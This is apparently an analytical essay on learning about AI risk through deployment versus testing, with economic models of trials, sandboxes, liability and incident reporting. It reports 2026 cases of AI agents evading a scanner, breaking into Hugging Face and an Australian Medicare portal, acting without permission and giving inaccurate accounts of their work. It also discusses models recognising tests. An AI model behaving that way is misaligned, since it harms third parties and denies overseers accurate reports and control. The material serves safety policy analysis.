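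Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about how many problems deception would hide. Nobody has observed the order in which superintelligence's problems appear, so Yudkowsky assumes that deceiving developers comes about midway. About half the problems would then first appear after AI had begun to deceive its developers. Christiano answers that researchers can study deception in advance. If they solve it, he argues, they can go on to study the remaining problems, and if they don't, those problems hardly matter, because deception alone would be fatal. Christiano's answer holds up better than Yudkowsky's guess as an argument about where to start.

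### How long a lesson lasts

A good record is also specific to one system, which developers soon replace. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI then launched GPT-5, and 392 days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a developer has little more than a year to learn from one model before a major successor arrives.

Lessons about people, such as what spammers want or how users become attached to a chatbot, can still apply after the model is replaced. A developer's findings about a model's own goals are less likely to hold for the next model, which is trained differently and has more options. The argument about critical tries depends mainly on these findings about goals.

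Suppose developers have found that one system is harmless, and t is the chance that the finding also applies to its successor. If it doesn't apply, the successor has the original 0.4 probability of harm. Developers must decide whether to deploy it for one period without knowing which case they are in. The expected return is

t − (1 − t)(0.2 + 0.4C).

For deployment to be worthwhile, t must be above 17% when there is no one-off loss, 50% when C is 2, 89% when C is 20 and 98% when C is 100. (The earlier limit of 37% included the losses incurred in learning from the first system and assumed that the planner could tell when the lesson no longer applied.) A lesson that is good enough for an ordinary product can therefore be far too weak for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

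Yudkowsky expects t to fall sharply at the worst moment, when a sharp gain in an AI's capability breaks several safeguards at once. *AGI Ruin* uses human evolution as its example. Natural selection shaped people to have surviving descendants, and for tens of thousands of years their behaviour fitted that aim fairly well. Then technology advanced very quickly, people invented contraception, and many things that had kept their behaviour in line with that aim stopped working at about the same time.

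Christiano considers this a poor analogy, because evolution had no plan and developers can shape an AI deliberately. He prefers the example of animal breeding. He thinks people bred for friendliness over many generations would probably be friendly across the present range of human abilities, although the method might fail far beyond that range. He also sees no reason for developers to jump from training a weak system to running a very strong one. They can keep training as capability increases, so each step can be small.

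The disagreement is about the size of the steps as well as about alignment. With small steps, t could be high each time, and developers could check it as they went. But a lesson with a 95% chance of still holding after each replacement has only about a 60% chance of still holding after ten. Developers therefore can't rely on old findings just because each step was small, and they have to repeat the research on each new system.

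People also need time to learn from experience with AI. A commenter on MIRI's *The Problem* suggested that three years of working with nearly human-level AI before it became obviously superintelligent would make a takeover about a third as likely. This is one person's judgement, but it shows how much the pace of progress matters even to people who take the danger seriously. Gradual progress up to nearly human-level AI wouldn't guarantee those three years. In a discussion of *Critical review of Christiano’s disagreements with Yudkowsky*, another commenter expected steady, predictable improvement until AI could do research by itself, and then a jump.

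### Whether the warnings of 2026 were enough

People who favour learning from deployment can point to two cases from 2026, the long-horizon model's evasions and the Hugging Face break-in. People discovered both and could respond to them. The long-horizon model's written reasoning even showed that it meant to get around a scanner. In an earlier comment on Christiano's essay, Marks had predicted something close to this, that AI might attempt deception before it was good at it and so give developers "some chances to iterate".

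These incidents show that w is above zero. They are weaker evidence that w is high, because nobody would be left to count an incident that killed everyone. A warning also helps only if people act on it. Christiano didn't expect a clear alarm that everyone would recognise, or necessarily a useful response if there were one. The response in the months after the break-in was better than he feared, since OpenAI moved engineers to security work and both Altman and Amodei called for limits on further progress. It is still unclear whether governments and rival companies will adopt such limits.

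The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to expect time to react. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform economies over decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they can make full use of it. They also expect companies to give a system important decisions only after it has performed reliably in less important ones, so a system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail long before it was given much responsibility.

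Slow diffusion would help a lot with harms that depend on adoption, such as job losses, and with systems that are merely unreliable. It answers Yudkowsky's argument less well, because a long record in minor jobs, like the ten-dollar loan in his example, can't reveal a system that behaves well only because the job is minor. Handing over decisions slowly also protects organisations less if an AI can get what it needs without permission, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

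### What would separate the two sides

Experiments on AI systems below a dangerous level of capability cannot prove what will happen above it. Developers could still test whether lessons from existing models carry over to new ones, without waiting for a disaster. Before training each new model, they would write down which serious failures they expect, how often each will occur and which safeguards will catch it, using only their work on existing models. They would then train the model and compare the results with their predictions.

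On Christiano's view, most serious failures will first appear in milder forms, and forecasts will stay fairly accurate as capability rises. On Yudkowsky's, new kinds of failure will appear together after a sharp gain in capability, without milder versions beforehand, and safeguards that used to work will fail at the same time. OpenAI's experience with the long-horizon model slightly supports Yudkowsky's view, because the model's persistence was new and the standard evaluations didn't detect it. But it was also a mild first case of a failure that could be much worse in a stronger system, as Christiano would expect. It would take a run of forecasts over several generations, rather than a single case, to decide between the two views.

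Failed forecasts would be more informative than successful ones. If forecasts repeatedly failed between systems too weak to be dangerous, developers would have little reason to trust them for the step to a dangerous system. If the forecasts repeatedly succeeded, that last step could still be different. How much the record should count would then depend on whether the last step was larger than the earlier ones, so developers would need to measure the size of each step as well as the accuracy of each forecast.

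They would also need some way to count failures that nobody noticed. One method is to deliberately produce a suspected problem in a weaker system and see whether staff who don't know about it can find and fix it. According to *AGI Ruin*, this is enough only if researchers foresee all the important problems, reproduce them early and find solutions that still work on the real system. Meeting all three conditions sounds very difficult, as Yudkowsky says. But researchers can already test whether they can reproduce problems early, and each time a stronger model arrives, they can check whether earlier solutions still work.

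## Tests, trials and sandboxes as substitutes for deployment

The argument for deploying AI to learn about it assumes that we can't learn the same things another way. In a 2025 interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues, Sam Altman said of AI's risks that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". But if the planner could learn nearly as much from a laboratory test or a small trial, they could avoid most of the losses of learning through deployment.

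### How accurate a test has to be

In the running example, with a prior of 0.4, full deployment with free withdrawal is worth 0.34. Suppose the planner instead spends the first period testing the system in a laboratory. The test catches a harmful system with probability p and never fails a harmless one. If the system passes, the planner deploys it in full in the second period. This plan is worth

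0.9 × [0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (1 − p) × (−2)] = 0.72p − 0.18.

That is more than 0.34 if p is above 0.72, so a test that catches three in four harmful systems is better than deployment to the whole economy. But with the steep detection curve (k = 20), the best pilot was worth 0.49, and a test would have to catch 93% of harmful systems to beat it.

False alarms also raise the accuracy a test needs. The imperfect test in the first section caught 60% of harmful systems but failed 20% of harmless ones. Waiting for its result was worth 0.144, less than half the value of full deployment. With the same rate of false alarms, the test would have to catch 87% of harmful systems for waiting to be better than full deployment.

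The required accuracy also depends on the prior. The table covers the case with no false alarms and free withdrawal, and its figures are new calculations based on Gans's assumptions.

| Prior probability of harm | Best plan without a test | Detection rate above which testing is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Full deployment (0.925) | Even a perfect test is worse |
| 0.35 | Full deployment (0.535) | 92% |
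| 0.40 | Full deployment (0.34) | 72% |
| 0.45 | Full deployment (0.145) | 57% |
| 0.50 | No deployment (0) | 50% |
| 0.60 | No deployment (0) | 67% |

An optimistic planner loses too much by waiting a whole period for the test result. As the prior rises, full deployment becomes less attractive, so a less accurate test is enough to make testing the better choice. Above 0.487, the alternative to testing is refusing the technology, and the test must be accurate enough for a pass to persuade the planner to deploy.

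If deployment is irreversible, a much weaker test is enough. At a prior of 0.4, Gans's planner then refuses to deploy without a test, so any test that catches more than 25% of harmful systems is an improvement. A possible disaster means the test must be stronger. If a harmful system that passed the test would also cause a one-off loss of 20, the test would have to catch 93% of harmful systems for deploying after a pass to be better than refusing.

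These thresholds assume that the test takes a whole period. Many take only days or weeks, so a planner can run them before deploying and still withdraw the system later if use reveals a harm. If the test takes almost no time, testing and then deploying is worth 0.34 + 0.8p. Even a test that catches one harmful system in ten adds 0.08, so the planner should run it if it costs less than that. The planner has to choose between testing and deployment only when the test is slow, for example because the harm takes years to appear.

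### A trial followed by a decision

Guerreiro and colleagues model a trial in which a limited number of people use the system before a regulator decides whether to release it to everyone. If n people take part, the chance of learning something is

(n/κ)^α,

where κ is the number of participants that makes learning certain and α is below 1. If κ is a million and α is 0.5, a trial with 10,000 people has a 10% chance of producing information, and one with 250,000 has a 50% chance. The first participants are therefore the most informative, as with the steep detection curve.

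The regulator decides in two stages. If the expected benefit of immediate use exceeds the expected harm, everyone gets the system at once. Otherwise, the regulator limits the first release to

κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)) people,

or to κ if that is smaller. N is the whole population, and Λ is the expected later gain per person from having the information, divided by the expected loss from one more user today. In the second stage, the regulator approves full release if the expected benefit now exceeds the expected harm, and otherwise orders the developer to withdraw the system.

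In the running example, Λ is 0.54/0.2, or 2.7, if the trial's information reveals the whole truth. If α is 0.1 and learning is certain only when everyone takes part, the best trial covers 23% of the population, and the plan is worth 0.42. Unlike in Gans's model, a trial that produces no information doesn't reassure anyone, and the regulator refuses the system.

The formula never gives zero, so under the model every system that is too risky to release at once should get a trial, however dangerous it looks. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a fixed cost of running trials would rule some of them out. More seriously, the model assumes that harm is proportional to the number of users, which leaves out disasters that a single participant could trigger.

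Their treatment of irreversible release is also too simple. They give the second period no weight, so the regulator only chooses whether to allow or forbid the system. But people who haven't yet adopted it could still benefit from what the first users discover. With the steep detection curve and a prior of 0.4, an irreversible pilot with 13% of users was worth 0.37, although the regulator would have refused the system if it had to decide immediately.

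The model is mainly meant to compare trials with taxes. A tax equal to the damage a system causes would give developers the right incentives if they agreed with the regulator about the risk. But suppose the regulator puts the probability of harm at 0.6 and the developer puts it at 0.1. A developer that had to pay for all the damage would still expect to gain 0.7 per period (1 − 0.1 × 3) and would release the system at once, whereas the regulator would refuse it. The regulator could correct the tax if it knew how optimistic the developer was, but developers would then have a reason to pretend to be worried, because that would lower their tax.

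A limit on the number of users avoids this problem. Every developer more optimistic than the regulator will sell as many licences as the limit allows, so the regulator needn't know exactly what the developer believes. However, outcomes in the model are evaluated using the regulator's own beliefs. If the regulator is too fearful, the limit will be too low, and the mistake won't be visible in the model.

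Financial regulators already use a similar arrangement. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced sandboxes in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted them, according to Guerreiro and colleagues. The EU's AI Act also provides for sandboxes. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a developer restricting itself.

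### When the developer knows more than the regulator

In that model, everyone sees the results of the trial. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) consider a developer that learns privately as it works. The regulator doesn't know what, if anything, the developer will learn, or how fast. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that gives the regulator the best result in the worst case.

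One proposal is to charge the developer a fixed fee for taking part, charge nothing more up to a set level of development or deployment, and ban anything beyond that level. The regulator sets the limit at the level that would be best for the regulator and the developer together if nobody learned anything more. The fee equals what the developer would expect to gain from reaching that level.

Once the developer has paid the fixed charge, it can't recover the money by continuing or stopping, so the charge doesn't distort its response to news. If it discovers a serious danger, it will stop before the limit, and the more cautious regulator would want it to stop too. But a tax on each further step could make a developer abandon a technology when the regulator would have wanted it to continue.

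The ban deals with news that would reassure the developer but not the regulator. Suppose a developer gains 1 from each period of use if its system is harmless and loses 1 if it is harmful, because it pays for only part of the damage. It will continue as long as the probability of harm is below one half. The regulator counts all the damage, a net loss of 2, and would stop if the probability were above one third. When the developer asks to continue, the regulator learns only that the developer's estimate is below one half, so it can't tell an estimate of 0.1, which would justify continuing, from one of 0.4, which would not.

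Koh and Sanguanmoo call the second case "weak optimism". They show that, without a firm limit, a developer can go on indefinitely because each quiet stretch makes it just confident enough to continue. If the regulator is sufficiently more risk-averse than the developer, the expected loss has no upper bound. This pattern is plausible for rare disasters, since nothing looks wrong until one happens.

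The limit also stops developers with excellent evidence of safety, which is a serious drawback of protecting against the worst case. In an extension, Koh and Sanguanmoo let the regulator learn too. The limit should then rise or fall with the regulator's beliefs rather than with the developer's willingness to continue. An AI company could therefore earn a higher limit by giving the regulator results it can check, such as tests that government researchers can repeat. A regulator without the staff to run such tests would have to keep the original limit or rely on the company's word.

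### Delaying the most dangerous uses

Acemoglu and Lensman use "sandbox" for a different rule. Sectors where the technology could do little damage may adopt it at any time, and the others must wait until a fixed date. This changes which sectors are exposed while a disaster is still fairly likely. The rule involves no supervised trial, and it doesn't speed up learning, because learning in their model doesn't depend on use.

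Such a rule can be better than a tax because firms consider only the damage they would suffer themselves. In the example with 2.6% growth, suppose a disaster in one sector would do damage worth four times the sector's output, but its firms would bear only a quarter of this. In a second sector, the damage would be twice the output, and the firms would bear all of it. With these values, the planner would let the second sector adopt after about 29 years and the first after about 40. Without regulation, the first would adopt after only 18 years, before the safer sector.

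A single tax on all users can delay both sectors but can't change their order. Any tax that delayed the dangerous sector until year 40 would delay the safer one even longer. A ban on the dangerous sector alone, ending in year 40, would produce exactly the dates the planner wants.

Acemoglu and Lensman prove in their appendix that some sandbox of this kind is always better than no regulation, as long as firms in every sector bear less than the full damage. In choosing when to adopt, a restricted firm ignores part of the possible damage, so making it wait slightly longer makes society better off. The ban should still end eventually, because the new technology's advantage over the old one keeps growing while its danger looks less and less likely.

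This policy requires the regulator to know in advance which sectors are dangerous, but that may be what it most needs to learn. The regulator could probably guess that AI is riskier in a power station than in an advertising agency, but it would find it harder to rank schools against banks.

### Testing before launch and watching afterwards

A regulator can also combine tests with evidence from use. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022) model a product that goes through costly tests and, if launched, continues to produce evidence on the market. The best policy has three thresholds for the probability that the product is good. The planner abandons testing if the probability falls below the lowest threshold, launches the product if it rises above the highest, and withdraws a launched product if it falls below the middle one.

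A simplified version of the running example shows why. Suppose a perfect test takes no time and costs 0.2, and a launched system can't go back for testing. With two periods of possible use left, the planner should launch without testing if the probability of harm is below 0.1, because the test would cost more than it saves. Between 0.1 and about 0.89, the planner should test first, and above that it should reject the system without testing. But if the system is already in use, the planner should keep using it if the probability is below 0.487. So at a probability of 0.3, the planner should test a new system but keep using one that is already deployed.

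Henry and colleagues then ask how to get a firm to follow such a policy when it profits from the product whether or not the product is good. Full liability, which makes the firm pay for all the damage from a bad product, is enough if the firm also receives the whole benefit of a good one. If others receive much of the benefit, full liability discourages the firm from testing and launching useful products. When others receive only a little, the regulator should set the ideal standards for approval and withdrawal and use some liability to stop the firm from testing unpromising products for too long. When others receive a lot, the regulator should drop liability and make both standards more lenient.

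Much of AI's benefit may go to people other than its developers, which would be an argument for a more lenient approval standard. But in the model, a product's harm ends when it is withdrawn. An open-weight model can't be recalled if later evidence shows it is harmful, so the standard for approving it should be stricter.

The paper notes that a new drug typically takes 12 years to get from its first tests to American approval, while the Boeing 737 MAX was tested for less than two years. Two of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, before regulators grounded the rest. Deployment revealed the fault and regulators could act on it, but only after deaths that better tests might have prevented.

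When a decision is costly to undo, a regulator may do better not to revisit it, even if it could act on later evidence. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities that produce information only once they are under way, and work out when a regulator should promise not to reconsider its approval. Such a promise would remove the main reason for deploying an AI system to learn about it, though what is learned could still help with decisions about the next system.

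Early testing also requires someone who wants the results. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its harms. If the firm spends a fifth of its resources on the investigation, it has a one in five chance of discovering the harm, but it is less likely to finish the product. The regulator can investigate only after launch.

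They find that rules which lead the regulator to make efficient decisions after launch give the firm no reason to investigate before it. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, a firm that reveals a harm only risks a fine. If the regulator bans such products, evidence might get the product approved, but the efficient fine then takes all the profit. To encourage early research, the regulator must accept some worse decisions later, for example by setting lower fines than would otherwise be best.

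This result depends on the regulator being unable to test a product before launch. A law that gave government testers early access to AI models would avoid part of the problem. Figueroa and colleagues also focus on products that firms can't easily change once a harm is known. AI developers can retrain a model or add safeguards, so they have another reason to look for faults early.

### The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

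In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to do complex tasks in ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex with less human help. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the *Wall Street Journal*'s report on the decision did not name.

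In the tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done (Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* relays these findings from the *Wall Street Journal*). However, it had become less likely to slacken when a task got difficult. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off in Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its work.

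This is strong evidence against the claim that developers can learn about such faults only by releasing a system. OpenAI found them before customers had the model, and the results changed its decision at considerable commercial cost. It could also compare the new model with the previous one, so it could see that the new model was worse without knowing exactly how much harm a given score would cause.

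One cancelled release doesn't show how often the tests are right. To estimate p, a developer needs to know how many harmful systems pass, which it may discover after releasing them. The rate of false alarms is harder to estimate, because the developer usually never finds out how many of the systems it held back would have been harmless. Free Press Journal calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model for safety reasons, so there are few such cases to count.

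Simulations can provide some of the missing evidence. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised software supply chain attacks in simulations that touched no real systems. Researchers can repeat such simulations many times and compare models under the same conditions, which would be impossible with real attacks. But they don't show how often such situations would arise in ordinary use.

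### When a model recognises the test

A test is also less useful if a model recognises it and behaves better than it would in real use. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and pollute less during it. Researchers had found the difference between test and road emissions by measuring a few cars on ordinary roads. An AI model might behave differently in a test even if nobody intended it to, because it has learned what tests look like.

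Suppose a test catches 90% of the harmful systems that don't recognise it and none of those that do. If more than about 20% of harmful systems recognise the test, it catches fewer than 72% of them overall, and full deployment becomes the better plan in the running example. More tests of the same kind may not help, because the same systems may recognise all of them. If 30% of harmful systems can recognise every test, ten tests together can't catch more than 70%, compared with 99.9% for ten independent tests that each catch half of all harmful systems.

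Developers can make tests harder for a new model to recognise by giving it real requests that people made to an earlier model, with personal details removed. OpenAI did something similar when it replayed situations in which its long-horizon model had misbehaved. By the rule of three, three million replayed conversations would probably include a one-in-a-million fault without exposing anyone to it, though a person or a program would still have to notice the fault in the transcript.

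The developer could then predict how often the new model will misbehave and check the prediction after release. If the developer predicts a rate of one in 10,000 from the replays and the real rate is two in 10,000, it knows that its tests missed about half the misbehavior and can allow for this next time.

Old records show what people wanted from an earlier model, but a model with new abilities will attract new requests, as GPT-3 did from sellers of dubious medicines. Replaying the records also can't show how a person would have reacted to a different answer, or how a school would have changed its exams after a year. And the records exist only because the developer deployed something before, which is a good argument for having released earlier, weaker systems. But a developer that already has many records has less to gain from releasing its next system early.

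### When a test reaches the outside world

The incidents of 2026 show that laboratory learning can expose people to harm, although in Gans's model it provides information without exposing anyone. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were undergoing an evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In both cases, people outside the companies bore part of the harm from tests they hadn't agreed to.

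Training carries the same risk. Mint reports that on 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline during training reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the run. That delay may be harmless when an agent is asking a chatbot questions, but it would matter much more if the agent were attacking another company's computers.

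To add these risks to the running example, suppose that a harmful system escapes from a perfect test with probability e and causes a loss of C. The test is then worth 0.54 − 0.4eC, which is positive only if eC is below 1.35. Testing is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of escape is below about 68% for a loss of 2, 7% for a loss of 20, and 0.7% for a loss of 200.

The possibility that a system will escape during a test is a reason to strengthen the laboratory before testing more capable systems in it. It is rarely a reason to skip the test and deploy, because a system that breaks out of a laboratory could also do damage when customers use it. After the September incident, OpenAI paused training, evaluations and tool use by its most powerful models until it had added precautions. The pause protected outsiders, but it also stopped much of the testing that would have shown the company how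 the models behave.

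## Who gains the information and who bears the risk

OpenAI decided on that pause itself, although the pause also protected many people outside the company. Most of the models so far assume that a single planner makes such decisions, sees all the evidence and counts every gain and loss. In practice, competing firms and separate governments decide. A firm that bears only part of the damage has a reason to deploy too soon, while a firm or country that can learn from someone else's trial has a reason to delay its own for too long.

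### Firms that count only part of the damage

In the market version of Acemoglu and Lensman's model, one firm in each sector chooses the technology. The firm keeps everything the sector produces but counts only the damage it would suffer itself, γ, instead of the full damage, δ. It therefore adopts the new technology once the threshold L rises above γ, while the planner waits until L rises above δ.

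They plot the market's path next to the planner's for γ equal to the square root of δ. A firm in a sector with damage of 1 counts all of it, but a firm in a sector with damage of 4 counts only 2 of the 4. The figures below come from putting this rule into the formula for L, with the same parameters as before.

| Years without a disaster | Planner, 2.6% growth | Market, 2.6% growth | Planner, 3.8% growth | Market, 3.8% growth |
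|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| 30 | 29% | 92% | 14% | 37% |
| 40 | 78% | 100% | 30% | 97% |
| Full adoption | Year 43 | Year 31 | Year 59 | Year 40 |

The safest sector switches on time because its firm counts all the damage. The most dangerous sector switches 12 years too early at the lower growth rate and 19 years too early at the higher one.

A tax on using the technology can correct this if the government can set a different rate for each sector. The right tax is the expected damage that the firm ignores:

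τ = μλη × (δ − γ)N/(ρ − gₙ).

At 2.6% growth, a firm that counts only half of the damage (2 out of 4) would switch to the new technology after about 29 years without the tax. The tax in that year would be about 20% of what the new technology produces, which is enough to make the firm wait. By year 40 the tax would have fallen to 12%, and the firm would switch when the planner wants it to.

The square root is only an illustration, and Acemoglu and Lensman offer no evidence on how much of AI's damage its users or developers would bear. They also assume that firms keep the whole benefit. If customers received much of it, firms would have a reason to adopt too late, which could offset part of the error. Each firm in the model also has its sector to itself, and competition could make the error larger. A firm with rivals may lose customers by waiting, which matters much more to the firm than to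 society because the customers can buy from somebody else.

### Leaving the experiment to others

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that use produces no information, so nobody in this market can gain by letting others go first. When use does produce information and everyone can see it, that information is a public good. Bolton and Harris (1999) showed in *Strategic Experimentation* that each player then has a reason to rely on the others' experiments.

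*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) gives the example of health authorities testing a new drug that is either much better than the existing one or useless. One success proves that the drug works, and confidence falls as testing continues without one. Suppose a good new drug is worth twice as much as the old one and produces successes at a rate equal to the discount rate. The formulas in the paper's 2004 draft then imply that an authority on its own should stop testing when its confidence falls to one third. Two authorities working together should continue until confidence falls to one quarter, because each trial informs both.

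If each authority looks after only its own patients, however, they again stop when confidence in the drug falls to one third. Starting from 50% confidence, they would eventually abandon a good drug half the time, compared with a third of the time if they cooperated. They would also learn more slowly, because each would test less while hoping to learn from the other's results.

With AI, deployment may reveal a harm, but the incentive is similar. Suppose two equal countries face the running example, where the prior is 0.4, withdrawal is free and full deployment always reveals the truth. A country that deploys expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.54 later, for a net gain of 0.34. If the other country waits, it avoids the loss and still expects to gain 0.54. If both wait, neither gains anything.

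Each would therefore prefer the other to go first. If they can't agree who does, and each deploys with a probability of 63% (which makes deploying and waiting equally attractive), there is a 14% chance that neither deploys. The problem is worse at a prior of 0.5. The first country would lose 0.05 overall and the second would gain 0.45, so neither would start, even though a trial would leave them 0.40 better off together. The second country could solve this by paying the first to deploy.

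Other economists have found limits to free-riding. Bolton and Harris identified an opposing "encouragement effect", in which a player experiments more now because promising results will lead others to experiment sooner. The effect is absent from Keller and colleagues' model, because the pioneer learns everything from a single success and later trials by others add nothing. Hörner, Klein and Rady showed that players can reach the efficient outcome in a wide class of these games if their payoffs include continuous random fluctuations. The more pessimistic results assume that players respond only to current beliefs and ignore who did their share of experimenting in the past. Governments do remember this, so a few of them could plausibly take turns experimenting.

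### Why AI companies don't wait for each other

Firms seem more likely to release AI models too soon than too late. In the running example, a firm that bore only a third of the damage would expect to gain 0.6 in the first period (1 − 0.4 × 1). Since it would not expect an early loss, it would have no reason to let rivals go first and wait for their results. Even a firm that counted all the damage would go first if an early start brought it customers worth more than 0.2.

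The companies' behaviour fits this better than it fits free-riding. If they mainly wanted to learn from each other's customers, some would hold back finished models while a rival's users tested something similar. Instead, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon less than a month after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI wants industry-wide rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Some companies have held models back, but OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. This evidence is circumstantial, and it is better evidence of the direction of the error than of its size.

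Free-riding may still affect research into harms. A company that pays for a two-year study of how chatbots affect children may also get bad publicity from it, while its rivals can read the results for free. Companies can earn money from releasing a system but usually not from such a study, so they could deploy too much and investigate too little. Hospitals, schools and small countries, which gain less from adopting early, may also prefer to let others try a system first.

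### When the developer keeps the evidence

An AI developer holds the records of what people asked its system and what the system did. Others, including rivals, regulators and customers, learn from deployment only what the developer chooses to publish, what the law makes it report, or what they notice themselves. Keller and colleagues assume instead that every player sees every result.

This makes the absence of bad news less reassuring. Suppose a developer always finds out if its system is harmful but discloses the fact only half the time. If an outsider initially puts the probability of harm at 40%, hearing nothing should lower it to 25%, not to zero. If the developer discloses fewer than one harm in four, the probability stays above one third, and an outsider who would have refused the system should still refuse it. Only the developer would know whether the system was harmful, even though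 the people exposed to it had taken the risk.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions. It was an experimental model, used only inside the company and without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and opened both public and non-public files.

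OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, about 55 days after it happened, during a review of old training and evaluation runs that the company began after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI told no one in Australia until 10 September, 84 days after the breach, when it notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It said it had spent the 29 days between finding the breach and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

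The notification went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days later. Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September, so the weakness the agent had found was open to other intruders for almost three months.

OpenAI's account also changed. In its first email, the company said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the minister repeated this. In a later statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI said the model had retrieved internal files and credentials, though no individual patient records. It also described activity involving three other Australian agencies. OpenAI may simply have learned more by then, but at first the government had little to rely on besides the company's own findings.

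The public learned of the breach in late September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it. On 16 September, OpenAI had published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six cases that did not include the Medicare breach. The framework puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests that this would explain the omission. There are good reasons to fix a weakness before publicising it, but the Australian officials also wanted control over the news. One wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent.

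At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged in parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents (Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*).

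OpenAI found the breach only because the later break-in at Hugging Face prompted it to investigate, and it then took another four weeks to tell the agency whose computers the agent had entered. This is good evidence that society does not automatically learn what a developer learns, although the known harm was small and the agent was being evaluated, not publicly released.

### What developers must report

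Several governments now require some reporting. The table sets out the main rules for developers of the most capable models.

| Place | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" under the AI Act; 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, under the code of practice that developers can sign |
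| California | Critical safety incidents, such as a catastrophe, a loss of control that injures someone, or a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents, under a law that closely follows California's | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred |

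The EU's code gives developers five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. If these deadlines had applied to the Medicare breach, counting from 12 August, the latest would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email.

But the breach probably fell outside the rules. It injured nobody and came nowhere near California's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The agent got around the Australian portal's controls, not OpenAI's monitoring. The EU's duties apply to models on the European market, and this one was never on sale. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but those summaries need not mention a minor intrusion.

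The reports also go to officials, not to the public. California's emergency office will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. These may show that a type of incident is becoming more common, but a hospital choosing between two systems couldn't use them to find out which one had failed.

The deadlines are also weak because they start only when the developer becomes aware of an incident. They would not have applied during the 55 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, and a company that looks less carefully has less to report. Reporting rules therefore work better alongside a duty to monitor. Companies also need some reason to look, as Figueroa and colleagues found for research before launch.

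On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the breach. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Such reporting would cover cases like this one even if no one had been hurt. The recommendations did not themselves create a duty or set a start date (EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government also plans a regulator that can evaluate models independently, and companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties (Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*). The government did not publish the review's findings, so Australians still know only part of what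 happened.

### Experiments without volunteers

Even if developers disclosed everything, the people who bore the risk might not be the ones who benefited. If users receive all the benefit from the plan worth 0.34 in the running example, and non-users suffer all the damage, then users expect to gain 1.54 (1 + 0.9 × 0.6) and non-users expect to lose 1.2 (0.4 × 3). The plan passes a test of total value but leaves non-users much worse off unless users or developers compensate them.

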